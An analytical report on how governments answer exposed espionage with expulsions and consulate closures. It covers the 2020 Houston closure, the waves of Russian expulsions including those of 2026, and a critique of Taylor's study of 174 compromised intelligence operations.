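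The closure came less than four months before a presidential election. The New York Times reported that Trump's campaign strategists, worried about his handling of the pandemic, were pushing an anti-China message. White House officials had privately described a similar strategy to CNN. A former member of the administration recalled that Trump had often resisted harsher measures against China because he feared they would harm his trade negotiations. By the summer of 2020, his allies were telling him that attacking Beijing would energise his supporters.

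Espionage and politics could both explain the closure. The FBI strongly supported it, according to Axios, and had reasons to do so in any year. The election and the pandemic probably explain the timing, since the "slow buildup" that Demers described would have justified the same order in 2018 or 2019. American officials tried to separate the decision from the disputes of the time, but they did so in the same week as Pompeo's speech.

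Axios pointed out that when Washington closed Russia's consulates in San Francisco in 2017 and Seattle in 2018, each closure was part of the fallout from a known event, first the interference in the 2016 election and then the poisoning in England. Moscow could see what it was being punished for, whereas Beijing could not have worked out from the Houston order which operation had gone too far or what it would have had to stop to keep the consulate. A penalty that depends so heavily on the state of relations gives a spy service little reason to refrain from any particular theft. The closure may still have conveyed a general warning, and Axios suggested that the administration might have picked Houston for that purpose because it was a low-profile post.

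### What each side lost

China lost its oldest consulate in the United States, which opened in 1979, had about 60 employees, and served eight southern states from Texas to Florida. Most of its ordinary work was issuing visas, and the closure made little immediate difference because the pandemic had already cut travel so far. China kept its embassy, its mission to the United Nations, and consulates in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

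The closure probably did only modest damage to China's intelligence gathering. Former officials told Axios that China did not rely mainly on its diplomatic posts for spying in the United States, but used graduate researchers, tourists and friendly community leaders, as well as hackers, whom the closure did not affect. Officers under official cover often spent their time watching Chinese people overseas. Axios' *China's consulates do a lot more than spy* (2020) describes consular staff refusing to renew the passports of Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority from western China, and telling them to return home for new ones. It also reports that the embassy and consulates paid students to demonstrate for visiting leaders. Closing Houston may therefore have helped dissidents in the southern states more than it helped companies with secrets to protect.

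The United States lost its consulate in Chengdu, which had opened in 1985 and was its main post for observing Tibet. American intelligence had also used the site. It appeared on a map of American surveillance posts leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, and in 2016 Chinese security officers reportedly seized a suspected American operative who worked there. China's foreign ministry justified the closure by saying that some staff had interfered in China's internal affairs. It had reason to remember 2012, when Wang Lijun, a senior official from the nearby city of Chongqing, fled to the consulate from his powerful boss, Bo Xilai, whom a Chinese court later jailed for life.

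Beijing had milder and harsher options than closing the American consulate in Chengdu. The mildest was to close the one in Wuhan, which was informally paired with Houston. The State Department had evacuated it in January, and an administration official said Washington had already decided not to reopen it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What closing a Chinese consulate means for US-China relations*. He thought this might soften China's response. Moon also noted this, but as a criticism, because it let Trump look tough at little risk. The harshest options were the consulates in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which were far more important to American business. Victor Shih, a political scientist quoted in Benarrous, Handley and Ramirez's report for AFP, took the choice of Chengdu as a sign that Beijing wanted to avoid wrecking relations altogether.

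Each government had five consulates on the other's mainland before that week and four afterwards. But the American consulate in Wuhan was empty, so only three of the four American posts could operate, and the pandemic had left those with skeleton staffs.

The United States probably gave up something harder to replace than China did. A Chinese official who wants to know what a Texas laboratory is doing can read its papers, attend its conferences or telephone from the consulate in Chicago. An American official has few substitutes for a post in western China, where the government controls the press and restricts travel. Cohen thought the State Department might have calculated that China would lose more, but nothing published supports that view with regard to technology theft, the stated reason for the closure.

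### Chinese technology collection after the closure

The best available figures concern open business leads. China's Ministry of Science and Technology posts "science and technology diplomats" in embassies and consulates around the world to look for foreign inventions that Chinese firms might license, buy or invest in, and it publishes their leads in a bulletin. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) covers all 642 leads published from 2015 to 2020. The Houston consulate filed 69 of the 77 leads from the United States, and more than any other Chinese post in the world. Between the closure and the spring of 2021, the bulletin listed one more American project, a virtual reality treatment for children's eyesight from a company in Massachusetts.

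Houston had filed about one lead a month for 67 months, and at that rate it would have filed about nine more in the next nine months. The other eight American leads (two from Chicago, two from New York and four with no post recorded) came at a rate of roughly one every eight months. The single lead recorded in the nine months is about what those sources would have produced anyway. The Houston leads stopped abruptly, and no other post seems to have taken over the work, at least in the bulletin.

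That seems to have achieved the disruption Demers wanted, but the leads were not thefts. In 2016 the consulate recommended Drylet, which makes products for treating waste water, and a year later Drylet announced a partnership with a firm in Nanjing. A lead could still put pressure on a company. In 2018 the consulate described a proposed joint venture that would own all the Chinese intellectual property of Carmell, a biotechnology firm in Pittsburgh. But the companies generally wanted the investment, and the deals were mostly legal. The leads also appeared in public bulletins, where an officer would not have reported a secret source.

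The bulletin is also a poor guide to where China was collecting technology. It lists no leads from the San Francisco consulate in five and a half years, though Chinese officials there are very unlikely to have ignored Silicon Valley. The Houston consulate may have been the one that used the bulletin most. In that case, closing the consulate ended its reporting to the bulletin as well as any real matchmaking it did.

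The pandemic is another possible cause. From 2017 to 2019 the consulate co-sponsored yearly events that brought about 300 American businesses together with Chinese investors, and such events would have been difficult to hold in 2020 even if the consulate had stayed open. Growing American suspicion of Chinese investment may also have deterred some firms. Testing these explanations would require monthly counts of leads for the first half of 2020, to see whether they had already fallen before July, and figures from comparable Chinese consulates in countries that did not close any.

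Even if the closure caused the whole drop, the loss to China was small. Fedasiuk and colleagues checked a random sample of 30 companies from the worldwide list and found that 14 had later worked with Chinese firms or otherwise exposed their technology. At that rate, nine missing leads would mean about four fewer partnerships. Some of the 14 had done no more than attend a conference or exhibit in China, and a few had dealt with Chinese firms before the diplomats filed their reports.

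In December 2020 Demers said that more than 1,000 researchers with ties to the Chinese military had left the United States. The Justice Department attributed the departures partly to the closure and partly to the FBI's interviews and arrests of such researchers in many cities that summer. Prosecutors dropped several of the resulting visa cases in July 2021.

The FBI's caseload changed little after the closure. Christopher Wray, its director, said in July 2020 that the bureau opened a new counterintelligence case related to China every ten hours. In a speech in January 2022, he said it opened one about every twelve hours and had more than 2,000 open investigations, about the same number as on the day the consulate closed. Because the bureau decides how many cases to open, a steady caseload is weak evidence that the spying continued at the same rate.

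## The mass expulsions of Russian officials and what they did to Russian intelligence

Russia has lost far more people and premises to expulsions and closures than China has. In the main waves since 2001, Western governments have expelled at least 1,050 Russian officials, many of them intelligence officers, and closed more than a dozen Russian premises. These waves are a better test than the Houston closure of how badly expulsion can damage a spy service, but they reveal little about how governments punish technology theft because it rarely prompted them.

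### The waves and their triggers

Most of the figures below for 2016 to 2022 come from *The Costs of Weaponizing Russian and Western Diplomatic Expulsions* (2021) and *Curtailing Russia* (2022), both from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave the totals for Europe since the invasion of Ukraine in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) and in a 2024 speech covered by the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*.

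| Date | Trigger | Russian officials removed | Russian premises closed | Russia's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | Arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow | 50, by the United States | None | Expelled 50 Americans |
| December 2016 | Interference in the US presidential election | 35, by the United States | Two compounds in Maryland and New York, then the San Francisco consulate in 2017 | Waited seven months, then made the United States cut its staff in Russia to 455 |
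| March 2018 | Poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer, in England | Over 125, including 60 by the United States and 23 by Britain | Seattle consulate | Expelled similar numbers and closed the American and British consulates in St Petersburg |
| April 2021 | SolarWinds intrusion, election interference and other complaints | 10, by the United States | None | Expelled 10 Americans and barred the embassy from hiring local staff |
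| April 2021 | Czech finding that Russian officers caused a fatal explosion in 2014 | 18 by the Czech Republic and 7 by allies, then over 60 more by the Czechs | None | Expelled 20 Czechs |
| From February 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | Over 600 from Europe by November 2022 and over 750 by October 2024 | Four consulates in Germany in 2023 | Expelled over 100 diplomats by May 2022 and more afterwards |
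| 2024–2025 | Sabotage in Poland | Consular staff | Consulates in Poznań, Kraków and Gdańsk | Closed three Polish consulates |
| September 2026 | Attempted drone attack at a German airport | Consular and cultural staff | Bonn consulate and the Russian House in Berlin | Closed the German consulate in St Petersburg and the Goethe-Institut centres |
| November 2026 | Alleged murder plot in Denmark | 1, the defence attaché | None | Expelled the Danish military attaché |

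The ten officials expelled in the SolarWinds package are about 1% of the total, and the hacking was only one of the reasons given. Everyone else in the table was expelled because of a mole in the FBI, election interference, violence or war.

Hanssen's case is the only other one in the table that began with stolen secrets. He had sold Moscow the names of Russians working for the United States, American plans for nuclear war, and information about an eavesdropping tunnel under the Soviet embassy in Washington. Some of that was technical, but the most serious harm was to American intelligence. Only a handful of the 50 officials had any alleged link to him. Washington expelled the others because it thought Russia had too many intelligence officers in the United States.

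The table leaves out expulsions of one or two people, which include most technology cases, such as the Dutch one of 2020. It also records only the reasons governments gave. Some of the officers expelled in these waves had probably been collecting technology, and concern about such collection sometimes influenced which premises were closed. When Washington closed the Seattle consulate over the Skripal poisoning, it said the building was too close to a submarine base and to the aircraft maker Boeing. MPR News' *Diplomats ousted* (2018) reported that officials regarded the consulate as a counterintelligence threat, a concern that predated the poisoning.

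Violence has also led allies to join in expulsions on a scale that the theft of a company's designs never has. About a dozen countries joined Britain within two weeks of its first announcement in 2018, and about 24 had within a month. In 2022 more than 25 NATO and EU members expelled over 400 Russians within two months, with Poland, Germany and France each removing about 40 or more. Japan expelled nobody in 2018 but removed eight officials in April 2022, citing war crimes.

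### Why SolarWinds led to expulsions

The SolarWinds hack is the main case in which a government expelled diplomats over spying done by remote hacking. The SVR, the Russian service caught in the Dutch case, had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers then went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

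The hackers did steal technology, including the tools that the security company FireEye used to test its clients' defences. FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating that theft. Microsoft found that the hackers had also downloaded some of its source code. The White House instead justified its response by saying that the intrusion had given the SVR the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems, and had left victims, mostly private, to pay for the repairs.

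The expulsions were a small part of the package that the Biden administration announced on 15 April 2021. The administration formally blamed the SVR for the hack, barred American banks from buying new bonds directly from the Russian state, and sanctioned six Russian technology companies that it accused of helping the intelligence services' hackers. It also sanctioned 32 people and organisations over attempts to influence the 2020 election, and eight over the occupation of Crimea. Because the announcement covered so many complaints, nobody outside the administration can say how many Russians, if any, it would have expelled over the hacking alone.

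The earlier comparison of Soviet and Chinese cases left open whether governments expel officials because the thief was on their soil or because he was Russian. SolarWinds helps a little, because it was a Russian theft carried out from abroad. A roughly equivalent Chinese case began in early 2021, when hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into tens of thousands of organisations. In July the same administration, joined by the EU, NATO and other allies, blamed China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors announced charges against four Chinese nationals over an older hacking campaign, but Washington announced no sanctions or expulsions.

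The two responses suggest that the state behind a theft matters at least as much as the thief's location. But this is only one pair of cases, and they differ in other ways. The SolarWinds hackers had read federal agencies' email for months, the United States was also responding to Russian election interference, and it had less trade with Russia to put at risk.

In two other cases, governments expelled diplomats over hacking from abroad, but the hackers had done more than spy. Washington expelled Russian diplomats in 2016 after Russian military hackers stole Democratic Party emails, but it was mainly punishing the use of those emails to influence an election. In September 2022 Albania broke off relations with Iran, and gave the whole embassy staff 24 hours to leave, over a cyberattack that had disrupted government services and destroyed data.

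Washington said that the ten Russians included intelligence officers, but did not claim that they had taken part in the SolarWinds hack. Expelling them could not disrupt hackers who worked from Russia, and the hacking continued. In early 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the same SVR group had broken into the company's corporate email and used what it found there to reach some of the company's source code again.

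### The closures and expulsions of 2026

On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives was found near a Ukrainian cargo aircraft at Leipzig/Halle airport, and German specialists defused it. On 1 September the German government said Russian state actors were responsible. Azernews' *Germany to close Russian Consulate in Bonn, Russian House in Berlin* reports that investigators had found technical similarities to equipment from earlier Russian operations. Russia denied involvement and accused Berlin of presenting no evidence.

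Germany ordered Russia's consulate in Bonn to close by 18 September and ended the agreement under which Russia ran the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin that German officials had linked to espionage. It also announced tighter entry controls for Russians. Moscow gave the German consulate in St Petersburg the same deadline and ordered the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural organisation, to shut its centres in Russia. The Russian embassy said more than 150 staff and relatives would have to leave Germany, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany, Russia order consulate closures in sabotage dispute*.

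The Bonn consulate was the last of Russia's five in Germany. Germany had closed the other four in 2023 after Russia limited the number of German officials in the country. The newspaper Bild claimed that 15 to 20 officers of Russia's three main intelligence services had worked at the Bonn consulate as diplomats, and LB.ua's *У німецькому Бонні закривають російське консульство* (2026) repeats the figure. Bild did not say how it knew. The report adds that European diplomats thought the consulate had supported operations against the EU's institutions and NATO's headquarters in Belgium.

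The Russian consulate in Bonn had already figured in a spying case involving military technology. According to Adevărul's *Germania închide consulatul rus din Bonn*, Thomas H., an officer in the German army's procurement agency, offered it his services unprompted. Police arrested him in August 2023. He admitted photographing military documents and putting them through the consulate's letterbox, and a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. Germany closed the consulate only three years after his arrest, in response to an attempted bombing.

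The Danish case also began with an alleged attack. On 20 November 2026 Denmark's security service, PET, said it suspected Russian intelligence of planning to kill Kyivstoner, a Ukrainian-American rapper, at a concert near Copenhagen in September. Police had stopped three people in a car near the venue and found firearms and knives. The Standard's *Denmark expels Russian diplomat over attempt to kill Ukrainian rapper* reports that police suspect Loyal to Familia, a gang banned in Denmark, of helping to plan the killing. The suspects deny the charges, according to Fakti's *Russia Expels Danish Military Attaché in Tit-for-Tat Move*, and no court has yet tested them. The Russian embassy said Denmark had offered no evidence.

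Denmark gave the Russian defence attaché seven days to leave. The foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, called the expulsion a "signal" to Russia, which sounds more like retorsion than the removal of an officer caught taking part. On 1 December Russia expelled Denmark's military attaché in return (*Russia expels Denmark's military attache in retaliatory move*, The Straits Times).

### How many spies left Europe

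The strongest claims about the damage come from the heads of MI6 and MI5. In July 2022 Richard Moore, then chief of MI6, told a conference in Aspen, Colorado, that "roughly half" of the Russian intelligence officers under diplomatic cover in Europe had been expelled, "north of 400" people. His service reckoned that this had "probably" halved Russia's ability to spy there. The quotations are from The Record's *MI6 chief*, and Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Richard Moore* (2022) has a rougher transcript. That November McCallum said that Europe had expelled more than 600 Russian officials, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies. He called it the "most significant strategic blow" to the Russian services in recent European history. By October 2024 his count was over 750, the great majority of them spies.

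If 400 was half, Russia had about 800 officers under official cover in Europe before the invasion and about 400 that summer. If most of the roughly 150 officials expelled between the two MI5 speeches were also spies, about 300 would be left, plus any replacements Russia managed to place. MI5 has published no such figure.

Both men had seen evidence that nobody outside the services can check, but they also had reasons to make the damage sound severe. They wanted allied governments to keep refusing visas to Russian replacements, their own services had helped to organise the expulsions, and McCallum used the same speech to support a national security bill then before Parliament. Some of their claims therefore deserve more trust than others.

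The number of officials expelled is reliable because host governments announced most of the expulsions. Axios' *U.S. and Europe crack down on Russian spies* counted more than 400 expelled from Europe and the United States in the first weeks of the war, and CSIS counted more than 450 worldwide by about May 2022.

The number of spies among those expelled is a matter of judgement. France expelled 41 Russians but publicly accused only six of espionage, after a long investigation. The other 35 may have included many intelligence officers whom France knew about but had not caught, and CSIS says the true number of spies expelled was probably higher than governments admitted. But governments were also protesting against the killings at Bucha, which they could do by expelling real diplomats. The British figures are also rough. Moore said "north of 400" in July and McCallum said "over 400" in November,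 though the total number of expulsions had grown in between.

The claim that Russia's ability to spy has halved is the weakest of the three. Moore did not explain how MI6 had measured it, and the estimate may be little more than the share of officers expelled. Expelling half the officers could have reduced the intelligence Russia collects by less than half, because a host country can expel only the officers it has identified, and those were probably the easiest to watch and the least productive. The reduction could also have been more than half, because a security service with half as many officers to follow can watch each one far more closely.

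### Whether the damage lasts

The KGB in London partly recovered from Operation FOOT within a few years, and what happened after the Skripal expulsions fits that pattern. The Netherlands expelled two Russians in 2018, but by 2020 the SVR was running a network in the Dutch high-tech sector.

Western services have tried harder this time to keep the posts empty. McCallum said in 2022 that Britain had refused over 100 Russian diplomatic visa applications on national security grounds since it expelled 23 officers in 2018, or more than four for every officer expelled. Some may have been repeat applications for the same post, but Moscow evidently kept trying to refill its embassy, which suggests that it valued official cover and still wanted to spy on Britain.

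European services also share the names of expelled officers, so that someone expelled from one country cannot easily reappear in another. Paton Walsh reports in *Russian spying in Europe dealt 'significant blow' since Ukraine war* that McCallum said after his speech he hoped many trained Russian officers would be of far less use outside Russia "for many years to come". The Soviet Union could move expelled officers from one country to the next, so sharing names could make the damage last longer than before.

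The effect of the expulsions depends on every government holding to the policy, and Hungary and Turkey declined to expel anyone in 2022. A Russian officer accredited in one country of Europe's open-border area could travel to the others fairly easily, and only in October 2025 did the EU agree to require Russian diplomats to give notice of such trips. CSIS expected the effects of the 2022 wave to last because European countries were unlikely to accept replacements in the near future. But if relations with Moscow improve, governments will have to approve Russian diplomats again, and some of those will be spies.

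### Criminals, proxies and officers without diplomatic posts

McCallum himself said in October 2025 that, because so many of its spies had been expelled from their embassies, Russia had turned to recruiting people on social media, instructing them through encrypted apps and paying them in cryptocurrency. He gave two examples. Six Bulgarians who carried out surveillance and other work for Russia in Britain and across Europe received about fifty years in prison between them, and five men were convicted over a fire at an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) contains the full text of his remarks.

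The convictions are better evidence than the speeches, because defendants could contest the facts in court. They establish that Russia used such people, but not that it did so because of the expulsions. Russia was fighting a war and wanted to burn warehouses and frighten its enemies, and a hired criminal is cheaper than a trained officer for that work and easier to disown. It might have hired them even with full embassies. The expulsions and the war probably both pushed Russia toward using them.

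Hired criminals also do worse work. McCallum said in 2024 that proxies had made Russian operations less professional and easier to disrupt, and the Danish plot, if PET is right about it, ended when police stopped a car. But MI5's figures do not show a fall in activity. It reported 48% more investigations into threats from foreign states in the year to October 2024, and over the following year the number of people under investigation for such activity rose 35%. These figures are weak evidence about Russia alone, because they include Iran and China and partly reflect where MI5 chose to put its staff.

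A young man hired over a messaging app can set fire to a building, but he is unlikely to persuade a semiconductor engineer to hand over a design, which takes technical knowledge and months of careful meetings. Neither the Bulgarian ring nor the warehouse fire was mainly about stealing technology. If expulsions have pushed Russia from trained officers towards petty criminals, they may have reduced technology theft more than one would infer from the rising number of sabotage cases. No government has published figures that would show whether they did.

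Russia could instead use officers under non-official cover, who can do such work. Moore took comfort in two arrests in 2022. One was of Pablo González, a Spanish journalist whom Poland accused of working for the GRU. The other was of the officer with a false Brazilian identity, whom the Dutch had sent back to Brazil, which jailed him. Neither arrest is evidence that Russia turned to such officers because of the expulsions. Poland arrested González in February 2022, before nearly all of the expulsions, and the other man had spent more than a decade building his identity. González went to Moscow in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, so even an officer without immunity may not stay in prison long if his service wants him back. McCallum warned proxies in Britain that nobody would exchange them.

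Officers with diplomatic cover and officers without it can support each other. The Insider's *Russian military attaché expelled from Denmark over plot to assassinate Ukrainian rapper* identifies the expelled attaché as a GRU officer with links to its programme for sending officers abroad without diplomatic cover. Neither Denmark nor Russia has confirmed this. If it is right, expelling the attaché could also have disrupted the work of officers Denmark had not found.

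The expulsions also did not stop Russia's hackers. The SVR's second theft of Microsoft source code came after the largest removal of Russian officials in history.

### What the expelling states lost

Russia answered nearly every expulsion in kind. Western governments said the people they expelled were mostly spies, but CSIS notes that many of those Moscow expelled in return were actual diplomats, including many of the 70 or more Americans expelled between 2018 and early 2021.

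The United States lost the most. It closed its consulates in St Petersburg, Vladivostok and Yekaterinburg, and its staff across Russia fell from about 1,200 in early 2017 to about 120 in late 2021, after Moscow barred it from hiring local people. By the spring of 2021 the embassy could offer only emergency help to Americans and immigrant visas in life-or-death cases. Ordinary Russians who wanted to visit the United States had to apply for visas in another country. CSIS suspects the Kremlin did not mind, since it also wanted its citizens to have less contact with Westerners.

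One round of retaliation can nearly shut down a small country's embassy. In 2021 Russia had over 100 people at its Prague embassy, far more than the Czechs had in Moscow. After the Czechs expelled 18 Russians and Russia expelled 20 Czechs, the Czech embassy almost stopped working, while the Russian one kept running. Prague asked Moscow to let some of its staff stay. When Moscow refused, Prague ordered more than 60 Russian embassy employees to leave, which cut the embassy to the size of its own in Moscow. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention, which covers limits on embassy size, allowed this. The cut also ended Russia's advantage in staff numbers, an advantage the Soviet Union had used against Britain before 1971.

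Governments that expel diplomats also lose information about the other country when it expels theirs in return. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said in 2022 that Russia's diplomats in Canada were "not being helpful" but that he had to weigh this against having Canadians in Moscow who could report on what Russians thought and support Canadian citizens there. CSIS warned in 2021 that excessive expulsions would leave nobody to call when an incident occurred and would raise the risk of miscalculation.

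Western spies rely on diplomatic posts as much as Russian spies do, so Russia's retaliation must have hurt Western intelligence too, though its chiefs do not say how much. The one public test suggests the damage had limits. By the end of 2021 the American consulates had closed and the embassy had shrunk, yet Moore says the American and British services knew Putin's plan for the invasion before it began. They may have learned it from intercepted messages or from agents they met outside Russia, neither of which would have required an embassy.

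Germany's only remaining post in Russia is its embassy in Moscow. Germany must also keep paying for the upkeep of the empty Russian consulates, because international law restricts how a host country can use such buildings. Russian citizens in Germany, who number at least several hundred thousand, have lost their last consulate. If Berlin wants to punish Moscow by acting against Russian missions again, it will have to expel staff from the Russian embassy, and Moscow will probably expel German embassy staff in return.

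## What 174 exposed operations show about diplomatic consequences

Most of the cases described so far are on record because a government expelled somebody, so they cannot show how often expulsion follows when a spying operation is exposed. In *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, Taylor (2025) collected operations that had become public, whether or not the victim had responded, and graded the harm each one did to relations between the two countries. Chris Taylor, a former Australian national security official who did the work as a fellow of Harvard's Belfer Center, found that exposure seldom has serious consequences for the spying state.

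### How Taylor chose and graded the cases

His case file lists 176 operations by 28 countries that came to light between 1985 and April 2020. He analyzed 174 of them, leaving out the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists and an allegation that Nelson Mandela had worked with MI6 because he could not sensibly grade either case.

The 174 operations cover much more than the theft of secrets. Taylor included assassinations, sabotage, election interference and defections because he counted anything intelligence services do as an intelligence operation. He included economic espionage only where it had an important state-on-state dimension, so an employee who sold designs for his own profit would often be missing. He left out spying on international organisations and all US–Soviet cases from the Cold War. The second exclusion removes Gennadiy Zakharov's arrest in 1986 and what was probably the relationship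 most prone to expulsions.

Taylor adapted his scale from the risk tables that intelligence agencies use when they plan operations.

| Grade | Expulsions and premises | Other markers | Time to recover | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | No protests or sanctions | Nothing to recover from | 148, together with minor |
| Minor | A few people, generally those directly involved | Perfunctory protest, small sanctions | Days or weeks | See above |
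| Significant | People beyond those directly involved | Anger, and sanctions on particular groups or individuals | Months | 16 |
| Critical | Scores or hundreds of people, and closed facilities | Economic damage, harm across many areas of policy | Years | 10 |
| Catastrophic | No separate marker | Broken alliances, violence between states | Five years or more | 0 |

A case from 2000 shows what "minor" can include. The United States ordered out a Cuban diplomat, José Imperatori, who had been in contact with an American immigration official caught spying. Cuba refused to withdraw him, so the FBI took him into custody and deported him to Canada. He went on hunger strike in the Cuban embassy there until Canada expelled him too, and he was home within a week.

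A case can show markers from several grades, and Taylor calls his final choice a subjective assessment of the whole, so the number of expulsions does not determine the grade. He rated the Hanssen affair only "significant", although Washington expelled 50 Russians over it. An alleged Australian bugging operation in East Timor led to no expulsions, but he rated it "critical" because it resulted in a damaging legal dispute and a renegotiated treaty.

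### What went with serious consequences

Taylor had to go outside his period to find examples that might count as catastrophic, such as Serbian intelligence's support for the assassins of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The 26 critical and significant cases (the "serious" ones) make up 15% of the 174. Seven of them came from the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2013. Excluding all 11 Snowden cases lowers the share to 19 of 163, or about 12%.

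Ordinary human intelligence, in which an officer recruits someone with access to secrets, did the least harm. More than 98% of these cases had minor or negligible consequences, and none was critical. Interception and hacking account for 43% of the serious cases. Taylor warns that these figures exaggerate the difference, since interception operations that cause no row seldom become public. Recruited agents often go on trial, so even their mild cases reach the newspapers.

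The best predictor of diplomatic consequences was what the operation had done. Taylor called an operation "more egregious" if it killed people, caused loss, interfered in politics, intruded on a national leader or broke some other strong norm. Such operations make up 80% of the critical cases and 65% of all the serious ones, but only 9% of the rest. His figures imply that somewhat more than half of the egregious operations had serious consequences, compared with about one in sixteen of the others.

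He counts 17 of the 26 as cases of violence, destruction or spying on leaders' personal communications. Four others were what he calls intelligence "coups", thefts large enough to alarm any target:

- Jonathan Pollard, an American analyst, passed secrets to Israel.
- Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, defected to Britain.
- Robert Hanssen spied on the FBI for Moscow.
- Chinese hackers took the records of the US Office of Personnel Management.

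Other factors mattered less. Countries with a historical or cultural sensitivity to the spying state, or to surveillance in general, were the target in 60% of critical cases and 21% of the mild ones. The timing was awkward in about half of the serious cases and in 17% of the rest. Heavy publicity accompanied serious consequences, but Taylor thinks the publicity was usually a result of the quarrel, not its cause. The relative power of the two states explained little.

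Exposed spying on allies and friends had serious consequences in 18.9% of cases, against 6.4% for neutral countries. For relations that Taylor classes as "complicated", his percentages imply about 11 serious cases in 61, or 18%, nearly as high as for allies and friends. He puts the United States and China in that category from about 2010 onwards.

Taylor's most surprising advice is about what a government should say when another catches it spying. In his figures, denial was the first response in 68% of the serious cases and 41% of the mild ones. An unrepentant response seemed safer, but it came first in only two of the 26 serious cases (8%) and in the same share of mild ones, so it was neither over- nor under-represented among the serious cases. Refusing to comment did better than either, at 27% of the serious cases and 49% of the mild ones. The seriousness of a case may also influence the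 response, because a government that has just tried to poison someone abroad is unlikely to admit it.

### Percentages that do not match the tables

Taylor lists all 26 serious cases with his ratings, so readers can check his arithmetic. The main totals and the figures for egregious operations are correct, but several other figures are wrong.

| Measure | Taylor's text | Count of his listed cases |
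|---|---|---|
| Critical cases between allies or friends | 27% | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Serious cases between allies or friends | 33% | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Serious cases with a less powerful target | 55% | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Serious cases in which the spying state first denied it | 68% | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| Serious cases with Russia as the spying state | 4 | 5 |
| Serious cases with the United States as the spying state | 4 | 5, including one joint operation |

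No whole number of cases out of ten gives 27%. Taylor says he excluded cases where a factor varied among several targets, but that does not explain these discrepancies. The list may have changed after he calculated the percentages. Most of the differences are too small to matter, and the corrected figure for less powerful targets supports his argument that power explains little.

One discrepancy affects the study's conclusion about whether spying on adversaries or on neutrals does more damage. According to the summary, spying on adversaries did less, and Taylor repeats this in an article about his findings, The Strategist's *Not so risky after all* (2025). The figures in the body of the study show the opposite, with serious consequences in 12.5% of cases involving adversaries and 6.4% of those involving neutrals. The body is more likely to be right, but his list has only three serious cases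 between adversaries and two between neutrals, so neither version deserves much weight.

### The technology cases

Only two of the 26 serious cases centre on commercial and technical secrets. These are the American indictments of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 in 2014 and of Jiangsu state security officers in 2018. Two of the Snowden cases also had a commercial side, since American and Canadian agencies had spied on Brazil's state oil company and its mining and energy ministry. But the surveillance of President Dilma Rousseff's communications probably caused most of the anger in Brazil.

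The two Chinese cases fit Taylor's explanation badly, since nobody died, no leader was spied on, and he rated both operations as neutral on egregiousness. They also fit his scale badly, because a significant case should involve expulsions beyond the people directly responsible, and the entries for these two record none. Taylor seems to have graded the Unit 61398 case as significant because of the threat of sanctions that preceded the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking. The Jiangsu entry mentions only the charges and the arrest of Xu Yanjun in Belgium.

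The theft of the personnel records has the same grade, although Taylor's notes quote the journalist David Sanger's remark that China "paid no price" for it. Taylor argues that charging intelligence officers who were out of reach shows how seriously Washington took the matter. That may be so, but the victim's anger doesn't measure what the spying state lost.

The appendix to the Belfer Center's *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020* (2025) contains Taylor's notes on each case, which give more detail on China than his percentages do. China is the spying state in 53 entries, more than any other country. Taylor graded the consequences as negligible in 43 of these, minor in seven and significant in three.

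Roughly 14 of the 53 operations targeted technology, including weapons design. Eleven of the 14 had negligible diplomatic consequences. Noshir Gowadia, who had helped design the B-2 bomber, sold stealth secrets to China and was sentenced to 32 years in prison. Chi Mak, an engineer at a defence contractor, passed on submarine technology and was sentenced to 24 years. Neither entry records any American action against China itself. At least one of the eleven may not have been espionage. The case against Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons engineer, was reduced to a single charge of removing data, and President Clinton apologised to him.

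Only one of the 14 entries records a host state sending home people from a Chinese intelligence service. In 2005 Russia arrested the head of a company called Macheksport and two other executives, who had allegedly been acquiring Russian space technology with uses in missiles for China's Ministry of State Security. Russia charged the three men and quietly asked their Chinese contacts to leave. Both governments tried to keep the affair out of the news. In another entry, from 1993, the United States arrested Yen Men Kao, a Chinese national who had been acquiring military equipment for Chinese intelligence. It deported him to Hong Kong instead of prosecuting him, reportedly to avoid damaging relations with Beijing.

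Two of the other Chinese entries do record expelled diplomats, which helps show whether host states expelled Soviet officials because they were in the country or because they were Soviet. In December 1987 the FBI caught Hou Desheng, a Chinese diplomat in Washington, when he went to meet a supposed source with documents from the National Security Agency. The United States expelled him and a consular official from Chicago. In 2009 Sweden expelled a Chinese diplomat for spying on political refugees, after officers based in the embassy recruited a Uighur exile. Together with the two embassy officials Washington expelled in 2019 (whom Taylor's file omits), these cases suggest that host states expel Chinese officers they catch under official cover.

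But they may do it more gently. According to press reports that Taylor cites, American officials handled the 1987 case more discreetly than comparable Soviet ones to avoid damaging relations with Beijing. The State Department said the case had not changed those relations.

A French case shows how far friendly relations can protect officials from expulsion. In the 1990s, according to FBI officials, France's foreign intelligence service placed agents inside IBM, Texas Instruments and Corning, and American investigators identified French consular officials in Texas searching through executives' rubbish. Accredited Soviet officials who looked for industrial secrets in the United States were usually expelled, but Taylor's entry records no expulsion in the French case. The two countries' intelligence services had reached a "gentleman's agreement" in 1990 to stop commercial espionage, and they made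 another after a row over CIA activity in France in 1995.

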